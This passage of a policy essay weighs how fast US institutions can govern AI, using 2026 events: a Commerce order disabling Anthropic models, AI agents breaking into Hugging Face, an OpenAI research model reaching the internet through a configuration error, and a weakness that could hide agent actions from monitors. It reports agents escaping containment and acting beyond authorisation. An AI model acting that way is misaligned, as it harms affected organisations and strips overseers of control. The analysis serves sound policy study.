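Whether Anthropic should have had more notice depends on how dangerous the bypass was. Suppose it carried a 1 percent chance each day of an attack costing $1 billion, so that waiting a day would add $10 million of expected harm. Suppose also that the shutdown cost customers $5 million a day, and that a day's private notice would have let the company keep American customers online, avoiding 80 percent of that cost. Notice would then save $72 million over the next 18 days and be worth the delay. If the daily chance of an attack were 10 percent, waiting would add $100 million of expected harm, and Commerce would be right to act at once.

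Equal treatment is harder to judge without the government's evaluations. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, removing only Fable 5 gave little protection. The method also works only on models that a company keeps on its own servers. In mid-June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, and a letter cannot disable the copies people already have.

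The order also hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Organisations that defend computer systems lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that America's power to "turn off the switch" would damage American AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Some European lawmakers took the shutdown as a reason to build up Europe's own AI.

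Commerce could restore access to the models, but the Fed could not get back the money it paid to AIG's banks, so acting first and explaining later was easier to defend in Commerce's case. Because its order was reversible, Commerce could have made it lapse after a week unless it gave Anthropic and Congress written reasons for continuing. Instead, when Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

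## Whether these conditions could hold for AI governance

The Commerce Department could shut down two AI models in a day because it already had the authority and needed only one company to obey. Most AI governance involves more people and takes longer. It needs an aim they share, safety methods that work, staff who can inspect models, authority over companies that refuse, and a way to tell whether the effort is succeeding. By early December 2026, the United States met these conditions only in part. It came closest to meeting them on the modest task of getting companies to report incidents.

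### Producing more and holding back

Past fast programmes mostly produced or lent more of something, such as tanks, vaccine or dollars, whereas much of AI governance involves getting companies and rival countries to do less, for example by delaying a release or no longer training a model.

Operation Warp Speed needed only one vaccine to work, so each extra candidate improved its chances of success. By contrast, a pause in training a dangerous kind of model may fail unless every company able to train one takes part. If six companies each have a 90 percent chance of complying and decide independently, the chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent.

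Companies' decisions aren't fully independent, because each watches the others. Suppose two companies would each earn $7 billion if both delayed a release for safety checks, but only $4 billion if neither did, because accidents would drive customers away. If just one delayed, it would earn $1 billion and its rival $9 billion. Each company would earn more by not delaying, whatever the other did, so without an enforceable agreement both would probably end up with $4 billion.

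American carmakers were in a similar position in 1941. They did not stop making civilian cars until the government ordered all of them to, and they had war contracts to replace the lost sales. No government has offered AI companies anything comparable for holding back.

Some AI governance work resembles vaccine production. Governments can pay people to test models, repair vulnerable software and build secure computers without asking any company to give up a product.

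### The July intrusions as a test of the shock claim

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then reviewed its models' other activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised incidents.

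If visible harm were enough to make institutions act fast, binding rules should have followed quickly. The main responses were these.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Action or announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, as Axios reported | Action by one company |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Action by one company |
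| Late September | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Announcement |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House | Promise |
| 4 October | President Trump creates a task force on AI | New body, with a report due in 120 days |
| 3 December | The White House and the six companies set dates for the accord | Promise with deadlines |

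OpenAI acted fastest because it needed nobody else's consent. Its September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not tell the public until 23 October that training had resumed. In an earlier review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

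In the one-page accord, the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). If they keep to this schedule, auditors will start more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

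The US–China channel could be useful in this kind of incident. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would need a way to learn that Washington had not ordered an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who raises two open questions, what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI without announcing a breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The commitment is significant if both sides put it into practice, but it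 does not deal with agents that escape from a company's computers.

The July intrusions were neither necessary nor sufficient for fast government action. In June, President Trump issued his executive order on voluntary reviews and Commerce issued its order against Anthropic. A House committee also voted that month to put the federal AI testing centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). After July, most of the federal response was voluntary.

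The harm may have been too small to count as a shock, since nobody died. But testing that claim would require specifying in advance how much harm is enough.

A different shock did produce a binding rule. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported on ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset who had worked for an Nvidia customer. On 16 November, 18 days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Officials may have begun drafting the rule before the scandal. Commerce already had authority over chip exports, whereas nobody had clear authority over how a company contains its agents.

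### Whether there is an agreed aim

Trump has said regulation should not stifle AI, and Bessent thinks American companies' technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties, wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

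The elections of 3 November strengthened supporters of AI regulation. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and Democrats are well short of the votes needed to override a veto. Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

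There is more agreement on incident reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's task force, has said the task force is considering making reports mandatory. Leadership Now Project also wants mandatory reports, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand reporting. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can still agree that the government should know when an AI agent breaks into someone's computers.

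### Whether tested knowledge is ready to apply

Vaccine companies had years of research on mRNA and coronaviruses to build on, but nobody has a similarly tested method for containing a capable AI agent. In a September exercise, OpenAI found that agents could escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company found no easy route that also hid the agents from its monitors, which is encouraging, but it was testing its own defences.

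Encryption is a better case of prepared knowledge. For years governments have told organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up adoption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency could give specific advice at once because the replacement already existed.

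Even here, the preparation is incomplete. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27 percent of companies are on track to take the necessary precautions in time. It also notes that Anthropic had just announced that an unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems central to the new methods. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate threat, but the progress is a reason to keep testing a prepared remedy instead of assuming that it will work.

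### Staff and access at the AI institutes

The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). If each tester cost $250,000 a year, the American centre's whole budget would pay for 40 testers and the British centre's for about 320.

The American centre also lacks stable leadership. The Trump administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear the move will let politics shape the centre's findings, while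 others hope it will bring more influence and money.

Inspectors have better access to AI models than these troubles suggest. Both governments tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Chatham House notes that such institutes have agreements with AI companies that give them access other bodies lack. But the agreements are largely voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating when an inspector most wants to see a model, unless a law prevents it.

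### Whether anyone can compel companies

The United States has powers that affect AI companies, such as export controls and the Defense Production Act, but Congress did not design them to make a company report a break-in or repair its safeguards. Clayton said the government had "immediately told" Anthropic to help those affected after the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Such instructions may be enough when a company wants to cooperate.

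Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton's task force is chartered to consider whether the law should require companies to notify the government of hacking, security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027. Trahan objects that Congress has not authorized the task force.

States can impose binding rules on AI companies without waiting for Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will later require audits. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. Trahan's revised bill would override only state AI laws weaker than its own rules, so states could still have stricter ones.

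### Whether anyone can measure success

Operation Warp Speed could measure progress by counting doses, but counts of reported AI incidents can mislead. Suppose AI agents break into 100 organisations in a year and companies report ten of the intrusions. The next year, a law requires reports, safeguards improve, and companies report 64 of 80 intrusions. The public would see more than six times as many reports, even though intrusions had fallen by a fifth.

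Disasters are even harder to count because they are rare. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent. If regulation halves the risk, that chance rises to about 95 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the regulation had worked.

Officials can measure the quality of preparations more easily. They could count the frontier models that outside experts test before release, record how long companies take to report an intrusion, or check whether an emergency shutdown works in an unannounced drill. They can also easily check whether companies meet the accord's deadlines, although a company can hire an auditor on time and still have poor safeguards.

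### How much AI could change during the response

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this length has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the growth over any period is:

2^(months ÷ 4)

The task length would grow about 6.7 times in eleven months, the time from the publication of the coronavirus's sequence to the first public vaccinations, and about 23 times in eighteen months, the wait for Illinois's first required audits. If a model could manage an eight-hour task at the start, its successors would be able to manage 54-hour tasks after eleven months and tasks of about 180 hours after eighteen.

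These figures extrapolate beyond 16 hours, the point above which METR calls its results unreliable with its current set of tasks. They also depend heavily on the doubling time. At the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, eleven months would bring only a threefold increase. The danger a model poses may not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

Still, the models lawmakers study when drafting a law may not resemble those it eventually covers. A duty to report intrusions within 72 hours would stay useful as models improved, but a list of dangerous models might be out of date before the first inspection.

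### Four proposals

| Proposal | What it could speed up | What it would need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A Warp Speed for AI | Development of safety tools | Money and a test that the tools must pass |
| An emergency plan with set triggers | The first days of a response | Legal powers and agreed thresholds |
| Ready-made international agreements | Negotiation after a crisis | Drafts and named contacts |
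| A power to halt deployment | Withdrawal of a dangerous product | A new law |

A Warp Speed for AI would pay several teams at once to build safety tools and promise to buy the tools that worked. Chatham House recommends public investment in such tools, including secure test environments and chips that report how they are used. Advance purchase suits products that buyers can describe precisely. The FDA could ask for a vaccine that was at least 50 percent effective, but nobody can yet write an equally clear contract for a safe AI model. A government could, though, offer to buy a test environment if expert teams spent a month trying to escape from it and failed.

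Emergency plans would help with problems that no product can solve. Chatham House wants governments to define in advance which events would give them temporary powers to demand data from companies or restrict how they operate. Courts and transparency rules would limit those powers. Chatham House also suggests that the international network of AI institutes host teams of experts who could respond across borders, as medical teams do during epidemics. The House caucus plans a smaller version, in which members would use their contacts to investigate AI failures and advise Congress.

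The best precedent for agreements drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States led work on a full draft years before other governments were willing to agree. The draft saved negotiating time but could not make those governments willing to agree any sooner. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An agreed definition of an AI incident and a list of people to call would be more realistic and fill the main gaps in the US–China channel.

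A power to halt deployment would be the strongest of the four, but it would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was still testing those agents. It would not have applied to the September incident either, which involved a research model that had not been deployed. To be effective against such incidents, the power would also have to cover training and internal testing.

### False alarms, capture and abuse

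Any trigger sensitive enough to catch rare crises will also produce false alarms. Suppose officials receive 1,000 alerts a year, of which five are real crises. A trigger that goes off for 90 percent of real crises and 2 percent of other alerts would go off about 24 times a year, and fewer than one in five of these alarms would be real. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy had to confirm each alarm, about nine in ten confirmed alarms would be real, but officials would miss about one crisis a year. The first alarm should therefore start only minor steps, such as a demand for data, and officials should wait for the second check to confirm it before restricting a company.

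Regulated companies may also come to control the rules. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards. Such a body could start quickly and would have the necessary expertise, but its members would have a reason to set rules that suit themselves. A $5 million safety audit would cost 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. Legislators could exempt small companies whose models pose little risk, and let a public body choose the auditors so that companies could not reward lenient ones with more work.

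The danger of abuse is also real. A federal judge found in August that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and in November Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive. A president who could halt any AI model might use that power against a critic or decline to use it against a friend. Court review within days would reduce this risk, as would requiring officials to publish the reasons for each order. Neither safeguard would do much if the president chose not to issue an order.

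Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects a steady run of AI accidents that are damaging but fall well short of catastrophe, a pattern that emergency plans handle badly. If so, an emergency power might be in use almost permanently. Jackson proposes reducing the harm that accidents do, partly by drawing on civil defence and on preparations for terrorism after 2001. For example, a hospital could practise working without its AI systems and keep backups that no AI agent can alter. It could start immediately, without waiting for the US and Chinese governments or the AI companies to agree.
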